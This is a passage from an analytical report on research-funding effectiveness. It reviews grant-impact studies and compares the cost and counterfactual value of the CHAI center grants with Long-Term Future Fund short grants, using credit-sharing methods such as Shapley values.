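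The study also does not show that HHMI gets more for each dollar than NIH. If an HHMI appointment costs twice as much as the NIH money it replaces, 39% more papers works out to fewer papers per dollar, and 96% more top papers works out to slightly fewer top papers per dollar.

### What professors would do with a longer grant

Myers and Tham separated grant length from grant size by asking professors about hypothetical grants. They emailed about 132,000 US professors in 2022 and 2023, and 4,175 research-active professors gave usable answers. Each professor imagined receiving a grant for any research they liked, with a random amount from $100,000 to $2 million and a random length from two to ten years. The professors picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would enable them to make.

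The following table converts the results into the effect of doubling a grant's length or its amount, in percentage points:

| Change | Professors who picked it | Doubling the length | Doubling the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Move in new directions | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Enlarge ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
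| Be more accurate or reliable | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Only three of these ten effects are statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Longer grants and larger grants both made professors less interested in speed, and larger grants also made them more interested in expanding their existing work.

Longer grants did not make the average professor more willing to take risks. But doubling a grant's length raised tenured professors' willingness to pursue riskier projects by about 7 points more than it did for untenured professors. Myers and Tham suggest that a long grant encourages risk-taking only in professors whose jobs are already safe. An untenured professor faces a promotion decision in a few years, however long the grant is.

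This partly reconciles the survey with the HHMI study, whose scientists were so successful that most had tenure or could expect it. But the survey doesn't support the idea that long grants make researchers in general much bolder.

Length also turned out to be worth much less to professors than money. In a second exercise, they stated how large a longer grant would have to be to seem as good as a shorter one. The answers fit a simple formula for the value of a grant of amount *A* and duration *D*:

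value ∝ *A*^0.77 × *D*^0.23

On this formula, $1 million over three years is worth the same to a professor as about $810,000 over six. Myers and Tham put the value of an extra year at about $57,000, or 7% of the average grant in the exercise. (That is the professors' own valuation. A funder who wants them to train students may have good reason to value the extra years more highly.)

Professors may not do what they predicted in the survey, especially because the grants were hypothetical. Only about 3% of those contacted completed it, although respondents closely resembled other professors in their publications and grants. Respondents also had to choose exactly two changes, so the results show which changes professors would favor but not how much more research they would do.

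Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably has more effect on who applies than on what the winners do. This is another reason to expect selection effects in any comparison of CHAI with the LTFF.

### How much one more grant adds

A standard NIH research grant, called an R01, pays for a project over several years. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all R01 applications from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. A typical applicant would therefore have published about 14 papers in that time without the grant.

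Jacob and Lefgren think the effect was small because many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. Their result is the effect of winning this grant compared with losing it and trying other funders, which is much smaller than the effect of having $1.7 million compared with having nothing. It therefore doesn't mean that a medical paper costs $1.7 million. The result may be the right number for judging what one NIH grant changed, but it is a poor guide to what research money as a whole achieves.

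*The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (Heyard and Hottenrott, 2020) used 20,476 applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation between 2005 and 2019. It paired each winner with an unsuccessful applicant from the same year whose proposal had received similar scores and who had seemed about equally likely to win. Winners published about one more article than their matches in each of the following three years. They also posted more preprints, and their work received more citations. The effect was greatest for younger researchers and those near the end of their careers.

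The Swiss figure of one extra article a year is about five times the American one. Part of the reason may be that the Swiss foundation provides by far the largest share of Swiss universities' external research money, so rejected applicants have fewer other sources of funding. The two studies also used different methods. The Swiss study's matching can't account for differences in motivation, so it may overstate the effect.

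Other programs had smaller effects or none that researchers could detect. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) found that a grant from New Zealand's Marsden Fund was associated with 3–5% more publications a year, and 5–8% more after weighting papers by citations. Reviewers' assessments of second-round proposals did not predict their success, which makes near-miss comparisons more believable. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* reports no effect on articles or citations among Russian medical researchers, and notes that nobody had tested the effect of grants on productivity with a randomized study.

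Economists who study universities instead of individuals get very different results. According to Heyard and Hottenrott's review, Payne and Siow used the influence of politicians on US congressional committees to isolate changes in university funding. They estimated that an extra $1 million produced 10 to 16 more articles.

CHAI's two grants total about $17.5 million. Ignoring inflation, the NIH result would imply about 10 extra papers for that money, and the university result 175 to 280. Neither figure is a serious forecast for CHAI, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on the comparison used. The university result may overstate the gain, because a university that gets more money can hire people away from other universities, which then publish fewer papers. The NIH result may understate it, because grant winners leave other funders' money for other researchers, and the comparison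 leaves out that benefit.

For the 2016 grant, something between the two seems right. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to pay for a center soon, but Stuart Russell already had money for some of the research.

### Grants for training

Training grants have clearer effects than research grants, at least on careers. In another paper published the same year, Jacob and Lefgren studied NIH fellowships for postdocs. A fellowship led to about one extra publication over five years, the same number as an R01. But postdocs publish much less than established scientists, so the increase was about 20%. A fellowship also costs far less than the $1.7 million for an R01.

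*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* followed people who applied for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008. A fellowship raised the chance of later winning any NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. It raised the chance of winning an R01, which usually means that a scientist has started an independent career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points, so the NIH paid for about 16 to 22 fellowships for each additional person who won an R01.

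Results for awards to early-career medical researchers in the UK were similar to those for the Dutch grants described earlier. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports no significant effect on publications or citations. But winners later had much more research income, especially for projects they led, where the difference was about 1.2 standard deviations.

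Early success is also an unreliable predictor of a researcher's later career. In *Is science driven by principal investigators?*, Kastrin, Klisara and colleagues (2018) studied researchers in Slovenia who had led publicly funded projects. Those who had won a postdoc grant began with outstanding records but later moved closer to the average for project leaders. Of those who won one before 2011, 70% had not won another project by 2017. This does not show that the grants failed, because the study did not compare the winners with rejected applicants. Funders may have chosen people at an unusually productive time.

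### Studies of research centers

The HHMI and NIH money went to individual scientists, so none of these results is about centers. There is much less controlled evidence on centers, and most of it is discouraging.

The most direct comparison is by Gaughan and Bozeman (2002), who used scientists' CVs to compare the effects of research centers funded by the US National Science Foundation with those of ordinary grants. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) summarizes their finding that center funding did not seem to improve members' journal output but did improve their partnerships with companies.

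Scientists choose whether to join a center, so those who joined may have differed from those who did not. For example, they may have cared more about working with industry and less about publishing. If working with industry was one of the center's purposes, counting journal articles would have missed a success. Counting papers could also miss successes at CHAI, whose funder wanted new people in the field more than it wanted papers.

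Thelwall and colleagues also cite a study of research centers by Bloch and others, which they interpret as suggesting that smaller grants help productivity more than larger ones. That would be a reason to fund two smaller centers instead of one larger one. The finding does not show whether either option would do better than dividing the same money among individuals.

Switzerland has tried a middle ground between center and project grants by funding long, collaborative projects that cross several disciplines. Heyard and Hottenrott describe a study by Ayoubi and colleagues of 775 applications for these grants. Applying led people to do more research with their co-applicants, and even unsuccessful applicants published more afterwards. But winners' papers had fewer citations on average than unsuccessful applicants' papers.

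That is surprising for a prestigious grant. Ayoubi and colleagues thought that such complex projects were hard to coordinate, and that unsuccessful applicants had learned from writing their proposals or found other money. Their comparison did not control for that money. A team's average per paper can also fall if it publishes extra, less important papers alongside its best work. The result gives no sign that long collaborative grants produce better papers, but it isn't good evidence that they do harm.

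Germany's Excellence Initiative concentrated money on a much larger scale, in selected universities. *Field size as a predictor of "excellence"* reviews studies of its results. The great majority of the winning universities already had leading or average positions in highly cited research, much as Berkeley was already strong in computer science before CHAI. Very few universities moved up or down the ranking afterwards. One study found that productivity rose but scientific impact fell, and others found that the winning universities became less efficient.

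### Whether concentrated money goes further

Concentrating funding could help if a large group can share equipment, or if students learn from one another. It could also waste money if the best-funded scientists run out of time to supervise anyone else. The relevant measure for a funder is the marginal return, meaning the extra research from the next dollar, which can be low even for a scientist whose average return is high.

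Most of the evidence shows that each additional dollar of funding achieves less than the one before. *Big Science vs. Little Science* examined grants to individual researchers from Canada's main funder of natural science and engineering. Researchers with more money had more impact, but the relationship was weak, with funding accounting for at most 28% of the variation in impact. Some of that 28% must be due to funders giving more to researchers who were already doing well, so the effect of the money itself was probably smaller.

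The same paper cites an analysis by Berg, which found that the productivity of NIH-funded researchers leveled off above about $700,000 a year in funding. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* argues for distributing the money more evenly. A Quebec study in Thelwall and colleagues' review found that giving most of the money to a minority of researchers brought diminishing returns compared with a more equal distribution.

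CHAI's 2021 renewal averages $2.4 million a year, far above Berg's plateau, but that plateau is for one researcher's grants, and CHAI had roughly 25 PhD students and 18 affiliated professors in 2022. The renewal comes to about $96,000 a year per student. Diminishing returns would become a problem if the students all depended on Russell's time, but much less of one if other professors supervised most of them. An evaluator could find out by asking each student how often they met their supervisor.

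In Myers and Tham's survey, professors planned to spend a slightly greater share of larger hypothetical grants on their own salary and training, and a smaller share on pay for students and staff. They would still have spent more on students and staff in total. If the same shift happens with real grants, a funder who mainly wants to train researchers could prevent it by setting aside part of a center grant for students.

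### How far the results carry over to AI safety

AI safety has few large funders, so its funding is more like Switzerland's than that of the United States. When the Swiss foundation rejects a project, the applicants may have no other funder to ask, and the same was largely true of an AI safety center in 2016. The effect of a grant on safety research should therefore be larger than the 7% that Jacob and Lefgren found. This argument is weaker now that UK AISI also funds alignment research.

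A machine learning researcher who fails to win a grant can take a job at an AI company for much more money than a university would pay, an option most biologists lack. A grant could greatly increase how much that researcher publishes, because the company might publish little of their work. But it might add little safety research if the company would have put them on a safety team. An evaluator who applied a result about papers from biology would miss this difference.

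The NIH's measure of a successful career does not transfer to AI safety either. It counts former fellows who win an R01 grant, which is a reasonable test for biologists who want to run a laboratory. The five CHAI graduates at Google DeepMind and OpenAI would count as failures on an equivalent test, even if they do useful safety work there. High salaries at AI companies may also draw more trainees away from a center than a medical laboratory loses, which would reduce any benefit to the university.

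One argument for long grants is that they produce better research by giving people time to recover from failure. This argument is weaker in machine learning than in biology because experiments take less time. A biologist may need two years to discover that an experiment has failed, and a three-year grant leaves little time to try again. Someone testing a new training method may know within weeks, so a one-year grant in machine learning might allow as many attempts as a five-year grant in biology. The argument still holds for theoretical work that takes years, and for PhD training, which takes about as long in either field.

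The result about tenure probably carries over to professors. Russell had tenure long before 2016, so a five-year grant could plausibly have made him more willing to try something risky. His students had no tenure and needed to publish enough to get their next job, however long CHAI's funding lasted. The survey's implications for LTFF grantees are harder to guess. Like untenured professors, most have no job security, but many also have no promotion committee to satisfy. Someone who relies on successive six-month grants might benefit much more from a second year of funding than any professor in the survey would.

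The most serious doubt is that every study above measured money added to established sciences, which already had journals, departments and thousands of trained people. One more grant in such a field usually helps someone who was going to do similar work anyway. The first center in a new field might draw people to a subject they would never have considered, or it might attract nobody and close. Neither outcome would show up in an average across R01s, so an evaluator should use a large *s* when asking whether CHAI helped to create the field.

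Studies of older sciences are a better guide to the 2021 renewal, because by then CHAI was an established group making a fairly ordinary request for money to train more students. The closest measured equivalent is the NIH fellowship. About one fellow in 20 became an independent researcher because of it. If CHAI's effect on each student were no larger, about one of its 16 known graduates would have become an independent researcher because of the center. The true number may well be higher, since a five-year PhD in a center should change a career more than a fellowship for someone who already has a doctorate. But a claim that most of the 16 owe their careers to the center would need strong evidence of its own.

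## Sharing out cost and credit, and a worked comparison

To judge whether CHAI was good value, a funder needs to know what the center cost as well as how many careers it changed. The two main grants came to $17.5 million, but other money also paid for people and equipment at CHAI. The university covered some costs, and CHAI spent its grants more slowly than their annual averages suggest.

### What paid for CHAI

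Much of the extra money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the nonprofit that hires staff and buys services for CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* explains that this was because universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. BERI had already built websites and organized events for CHAI, and could also hire engineers.

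| Date | From and to | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy to Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launch, five years |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy to BERI | $403,890 | Contractors and part-time staff for CHAI, and BERI's core staff |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy to Berkeley | $200,000 | Students and postdocs, two years |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy to BERI | $705,000 | Machine learning researchers for one year, other support for two |
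| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy to Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Renewal, five years |
| Probably February 2022 | Open Philanthropy to BERI | $1,126,160 | Computing cluster and a part-time administrator |
| After February 2022 | Open Philanthropy to BERI | $500,000 | Interns, two years |
| Total | | $20,445,846 | |

The five smaller awards add $2.9 million, or 17%, to the two main grants. The true total is higher, because the table leaves out a January 2019 grant to BERI.

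Some awards are hard to classify. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — General Support (2022)* records $100,000 for BERI, which also serves other research groups. Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible* reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of a $17,000 grant to publicize Stuart Russell's book. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* describes the largest doubtful case, a gift of $775,000 in February 2025. Anca Dragan, who leads that lab, was one of CHAI's founding investigators. A sensible rule is to include an award if it helped pay for results the evaluator counts. This rule would exclude the 2025 gift from the cost of students who graduated by 2024, but would include it in the cost of Dragan's later students if the evaluator counted them as CHAI's.

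Other funders also contributed. In 2016, Russell already had $2.1 million from the Future of Life Institute, DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust, which supported his own research and his students. If CHAI counts any of those students, this money is part of their cost. The Future of Life Institute later supported BERI's work with CHAI. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which draws on tax filings, lists $365,000 for this under 2024, and the Future of Life Institute's *2023 grants* also lists a grant for the collaboration. These may be the same grant under two dates, so an evaluator should check before adding them together.

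### What the university gives and takes

Universities charge funders for administration, buildings and other shared services. Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits this overhead to 10% of a university's direct costs, so a $110 grant can include at most $10 for overhead. If Berkeley charged the full 10% on the 2021 renewal, about $1.1 million went to overhead and $10.9 million to CHAI.

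That is far below the rate that the University of California negotiates with the US government. *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025), from the university's head office (UCOP), reports that the average across campuses has risen from about 50% in 2001–02 to about 59%. UCOP says the negotiated formulas also apply to projects with non-federal sponsors. At 55%, the overhead on $10.9 million would be about $6 million, leaving Berkeley to cover $4.9 million itself.

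The real burden was probably smaller. Negotiated rates usually don't apply to some direct costs, such as tuition and large equipment. CHAI also describes its support as gifts, which universities often treat differently from research contracts. Berkeley would have had to heat and maintain its computer science buildings even if CHAI had not existed.

*Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025), from the US education union NEA, argues that universities absorb unpaid overhead to keep laboratories running and retain staff, and that small institutions are less able to do so. The union has an interest in higher payments, but the argument is plausible. A poorer university might not be able to run a center on Berkeley's terms.

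Faculty time is another cost that the main grants may not cover. CHAI had nine faculty investigators in 2022. If each spent a fifth of their time on CHAI, at a made-up figure of $300,000 a year for salary and benefits, their universities contributed $540,000 a year. A funder can reasonably ignore this cost if the professors would have held the same jobs anyway, but then it should not take credit for research they would have done anyway.

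| Cost of CHAI for one year, around 2022 | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI's planned spending | $1.75 million | Plan for 2022 |
| Support through BERI | $0.34 million | The four awards above, spread over 2017–2024 |
| Overhead the university does not recover | $0.72 million | 55% rate less the 10% limit |
| Faculty time | $0.54 million | Invented |
| Total | $3.35 million | |

The full cost may be nearly twice what CHAI itself spends, but this estimate is too high if CHAI's figure already includes some of BERI's spending.

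Short grants have hidden costs too. In *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), fund manager Oliver Habryka explains that he often sets stipends at 30% below industry pay, so some grantees give up income to do the work. He also thinks self-employed people need 20–40% more than employees to cover health insurance, taxes and administration. A short grant may therefore already include some costs that a university would pay for its own researchers.

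### Spending compared with plans

CHAI planned to spend about $1.75 million in 2022, compared with $1.25 million in 2021 and $1.65 million in 2020. The 2022 plan was a quarter of the $7 million a year that Russell had envisaged in 2016.

CHAI had around $11 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2021, and the renewal alone could account for almost all of it. Apart from the pandemic, CHAI may have been short of suitable people or supervisors' time, in which case more money would have added little. To judge the results so far, an evaluator should use the money CHAI spent. Dividing the two main grants by the 16 known PhD graduates gives $1.1 million per graduate, but that figure includes money CHAI was keeping for later students.

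### Three ways to divide the credit

Suppose funder A gives a center $3 million for students and salaries, and funder B gives it $1 million for computing. With both grants, the center trains ten safety researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field. It would have trained six with only A's money and two with only B's.

An evaluator could divide the ten researchers in three ways:

- *By share of money.* A gave three-quarters of the money and gets credit for 7.5 researchers. B gets 2.5.
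- *By what the last grant added.* If B joined second, it raised the total from six to ten and gets four. If A joined second, it raised the total from two to ten and gets eight.
- *By Shapley value.* This method, from game theory, averages what each funder adds over every order in which they could have joined. A adds six if it joins first and eight if it joins second, so it gets seven. B adds two or four, so it gets three.

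| Rule | A's credit | A's cost per researcher | B's credit | B's cost per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money | 7.5 | $400,000 | 2.5 | $400,000 |
| Last grant, B second | 6 | $500,000 | 4 | $250,000 |
| Last grant, A second | 8 | $375,000 | 2 | $500,000 |
| Shapley value | 7 | $429,000 | 3 | $333,000 |

Dividing credit in proportion to funding is easy, but it always makes every funder of the same work look equally efficient. It can't show when a modest grant for computing made the other funding much more productive.

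A funder deciding whether to give should consider what its own grant would add. If A is certain to pay, B should ask whether four more researchers are worth $1 million. Double counting arises afterwards if each funder claims what it would have added by joining second. A then claims eight researchers and B claims four, a total of twelve when there are only ten.

Shapley values always add up to the true total, so they are useful when several funders report their results together. For any number of funders *n*, funder *i* gets

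*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* + *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* is a group of other funders, |*S*| is how many are in it, and *v* is the result that a group would achieve. The sum covers every possible group, including the empty one.

Shapley values can be a bad guide to decisions, though. Suppose A and B would each have paid for the whole center alone, and the second grant adds nothing. Each funder still gets credit for five researchers, although either could have spent its money elsewhere without reducing the number of researchers.

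They also require a lot of guesses. With six contributors, an evaluator must estimate the result for 64 different combinations, at most one of which actually happens. Sempere used the idea only informally when he assessed the LTFF's grant for Robert Miles's videos. He estimated a cost of about 7 cents per view, then noted that Miles also received around $12,000 a year from supporters, so the fund deserved somewhat less than full credit. If credit is divided in proportion to money, counting the supporters' $12,000 alongside the $39,000 grant raises the cost to about 9 cents per view, still well below the 30 cents that Sempere also considered cheap.

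The evaluator also has to decide who counts as a separate funder. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. That year the LTFF gave Alex Turner $31,500 to supplement his research fellowship at CHAI, so about $14,000 of that came indirectly from Open Philanthropy, CHAI's main funder. Grouping money by its original source avoids giving such a funder too much credit. If three funders are all essential to a project, each has a Shapley value of a third, but counting one of them as two essential funders raises its combined share to a half.

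One of Turner's papers shows how hard it is to attribute credit. In 2020 the LTFF gave him $30,000 to study when and why AI designs would seek power. The *CHAI 2022 Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) includes a paper on that subject that Turner wrote with Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch of CHAI, and others, so the fund and the center could both claim it. But the first version dates from December 2019, so the 2020 grant can only have helped with revisions. Comparing the drafts would show what changed after the grant. Dividing the credit by funding would require knowing what CHAI paid for Shah's and Critch's hours.

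A center can also improve the short grants. EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020) announced that Adam Gleave, then a PhD student at CHAI, would help to choose the LTFF's grants. If CHAI improved his judgment, and his judgment improved the grants, CHAI deserves a little of the credit for the fund's results.

### Cost per graduate and per paper

Dividing CHAI's spending by its output gives these rough costs:

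| Results | Spending used | Cost per PhD graduate | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020–December 2021: 5 graduates, 54 papers | $2.08 million (half of 2020 and all of 2021) | $415,000 | $38,000 |
| May 2022–April 2023: 4 graduates, 32 papers | $1.75 million (plan for 2022) | $438,000 | $55,000 |

The spending and the results do not cover the same periods. The first row assumes that CHAI spent its 2020 money evenly through the year. The second compares a planned budget for one calendar year with results from a period that ended four months after that year did. The paper counts also differ in scope, because the 54 papers are by all CHAI researchers, while the 32 that Russell reports for the later period are by students only. The higher cost per paper is therefore not evidence that CHAI became less productive.

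The money spent in 2021 also didn't pay for most of the training of students who graduated that year. A better estimate starts with the number of students. Planned spending of $1.75 million a year for roughly 25 PhD students is $70,000 each, or $385,000 over a five-and-a-half-year PhD. At the full annual cost of $3.35 million, each PhD costs about $740,000.

All these figures count the whole budget twice, once as the cost of graduates and again as the cost of papers. If CHAI's work was half training and half research, every cost in the table would fall by half. Nobody has published such a split for CHAI.

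### The renewal against 342 short grants

Sempere's 23 grants from 2018 and 2019 averaged $34,941. The $11,955,246 renewal would have paid for 342 grants of that size, or 31 PhDs at $385,000 each. The earlier figure of 280 grants used the fund's lifetime average.

A crude comparison multiplies the number of people by four factors:

value = *n* × *s* × *c* × *d* × *q*

Here *n* is the number of graduates or grants, *s* is the share of those people who later work on AI safety, and *c* is the counterfactual share of that group. The delay factor, *d*, reduces the value of results that arrive late. Quality, *q*, is the value of one extra center graduate compared with one extra researcher from a short grant. The comparison leaves out papers on both sides.

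| Factor | Center: low, middle, high | Short grants: low, middle, high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 31 | 342 | Calculated above |
| Share working on safety | 0.31, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | CHAI's known graduates; illustrative for short grants |
| Counterfactual share | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 | Illustrative |
| Delay | 0.23, 0.55, 0.87 | 0.63, 0.79, 0.96 | The invented programs used earlier, under fast, mixed and slow AI progress |
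| Quality | 1, 3, 10 | 1 | Illustrative |
| Value | 0.2, 7.7, 121 | 2.2, 20.3, 105 | |

The short grants have a lower counterfactual share because a few months of funding probably changes a career less often than a five-year PhD does. Many applicants already work on safety when they apply.

With the middle values, the short grants achieve 2.6 times as much as the center. The low and high values give ranges that overlap almost completely, so the result depends on the guesses. Changing one of them at a time shows which matter most:

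| Change from the middle values | Center | Short grants | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 20.3 | Short grants |
| 75% of center graduates work on safety | 11.5 | 20.3 | Short grants |
| Center's counterfactual share is 60% | 15.3 | 20.3 | Short grants |
| AI progress is slow | 12.1 | 24.6 | Short grants |
| 20% of short-grant recipients work on safety | 7.7 | 8.1 | Short grants, barely |
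| Short grants' counterfactual share is 5% | 7.7 | 6.8 | Center |
| A center graduate is worth 10 short-grant recipients | 25.6 | 20.3 | Center |

The ranking reverses at a quality value of about 8. That might seem high for an ordinary researcher, but not for someone who started an organization, such as Gleave. However, short-grant recipients also start organizations, and nobody has measured how often each group does so.

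The ranking reverses if the short grants' counterfactual share falls to just under 6%. With half of recipients working on safety, that means just under 3% of grants bring in someone who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. The closest estimate is 5–10%, for AI Safety Camp, which is consistent with the 7.5% implied by the middle values. But a proper comparison group could easily lower the AI Safety Camp estimate to 3%.

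Using full costs makes the center look worse. The renewal would pay for only 16 PhDs at $740,000 each. If short-grant recipients give up 30% of an industry salary, each grant costs about $50,000, so the number of grants falls from 342 to about 240. The short grants' advantage rises from 2.6 to 3.6 times. Including the pay that PhD students give up would increase it further.

Interns partly make up for this. If the renewal also supported 50 of them, and each was as valuable as a short-grant recipient, the center's middle value would rise from 7.7 to 10.6, still well below that of the short grants.

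### Whether 342 good grants existed

The comparison assumes that somebody could have found 342 more grants as good as the earlier ones. That looked doubtful at the LTFF's size in 2020, but the fund grew quickly afterwards. According to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, so in 16 months it spent slightly more than CHAI's whole renewal.

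The fund made those grants anyway, so the renewal money would have had to pay for others. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications in that period, so it considered roughly 870 and rejected about 550. To make another 342 grants from the same applications, it would have had to fund about six in ten of those it rejected. Some of the grants it did make had little to do with AI safety, such as $200,000 for the forecasting site Manifold Markets.

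The fund's managers also came to doubt some of their own choices. When money became scarcer at the end of 2022, they raised their standard. Bergal and colleagues estimated that it would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year. Those grants weren't necessarily bad, but the next 342 would probably have been weaker.

Timing would have been a problem too. The fund received about 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023. At the late-2021 rate, accepting 37.4% would have produced 342 grants in about 26 months, but only if the fund had no other money to spend on them.

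By 2023 the fund had more good applications than it could afford to support, so it put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard on hold. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund approved only 159 of 825 applications over those 11 months. At the earlier acceptance rate, it would have approved about 150 more.

So a funder that spread the money over five years could probably have made 342 extra grants, though mostly after 2022 and with a lower average quality. With the middle values, the short grants would match the center even if only 130 of the 342 were as good as assumed and the rest achieved nothing.

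Open Philanthropy could also have divided the money between CHAI and short grants. Five years at CHAI's planned 2022 spending would have cost $8.75 million, leaving $3.2 million for about 92 short grants. But in January 2021 Open Philanthropy expected CHAI to grow and could not have known how slowly the center would spend.

### Records to collect from the first day

Most of the guesses in this comparison concern facts that a funder could have recorded cheaply at the time.

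| When | Center grant | Short project grant |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The director's other money and pending applications; a budget for going without the grant | Application scores and the funding line; other offers and their expiry dates; plans if rejected |
| At the award | Dated forecasts, with someone other than the forecaster to score them; written agreement on what data the center will share | One or two dated forecasts; permission to follow up every applicant, including those rejected |
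| Every year | Spending by purpose, overhead and unspent money; faculty time; each student's start date, leaving date, supervisor and source of pay | Money paid and returned; everything produced, including unpublished work; other grants and fellowships |
| 1, 3, 5 and 10 years later | Each former student's employer and team, whether the work is on safety, and how many people they supervise | The same facts for funded and rejected applicants |

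Each person should have one ID number across all programs, which would make it easy to keep the shared list of people suggested earlier. Each paper should have a list of the grants that supported its authors and the dates when they worked on it.

Funders can still do this when grantees want privacy. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 LTFF grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. The fund could use its application form to ask for permission to include such grantees in totals without naming them. For a center, the funder may need a separate agreement, because universities often accept gifts without promising detailed reports.

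Scores, rejected applicants' contact details and people's alternative plans should be collected first, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. An evaluator can still find most jobs and papers years afterwards.

The funder should also collect data on the two numbers that reversed the ranking, the counterfactual share and quality. The LTFF rejected about 550 applications in 16 months, so it probably had enough applicants near its funding line to estimate a counterfactual share. To compare quality, a funder could ask organizations that have hired both center graduates and short-grant recipients to rate each person after two years on the same written scale.
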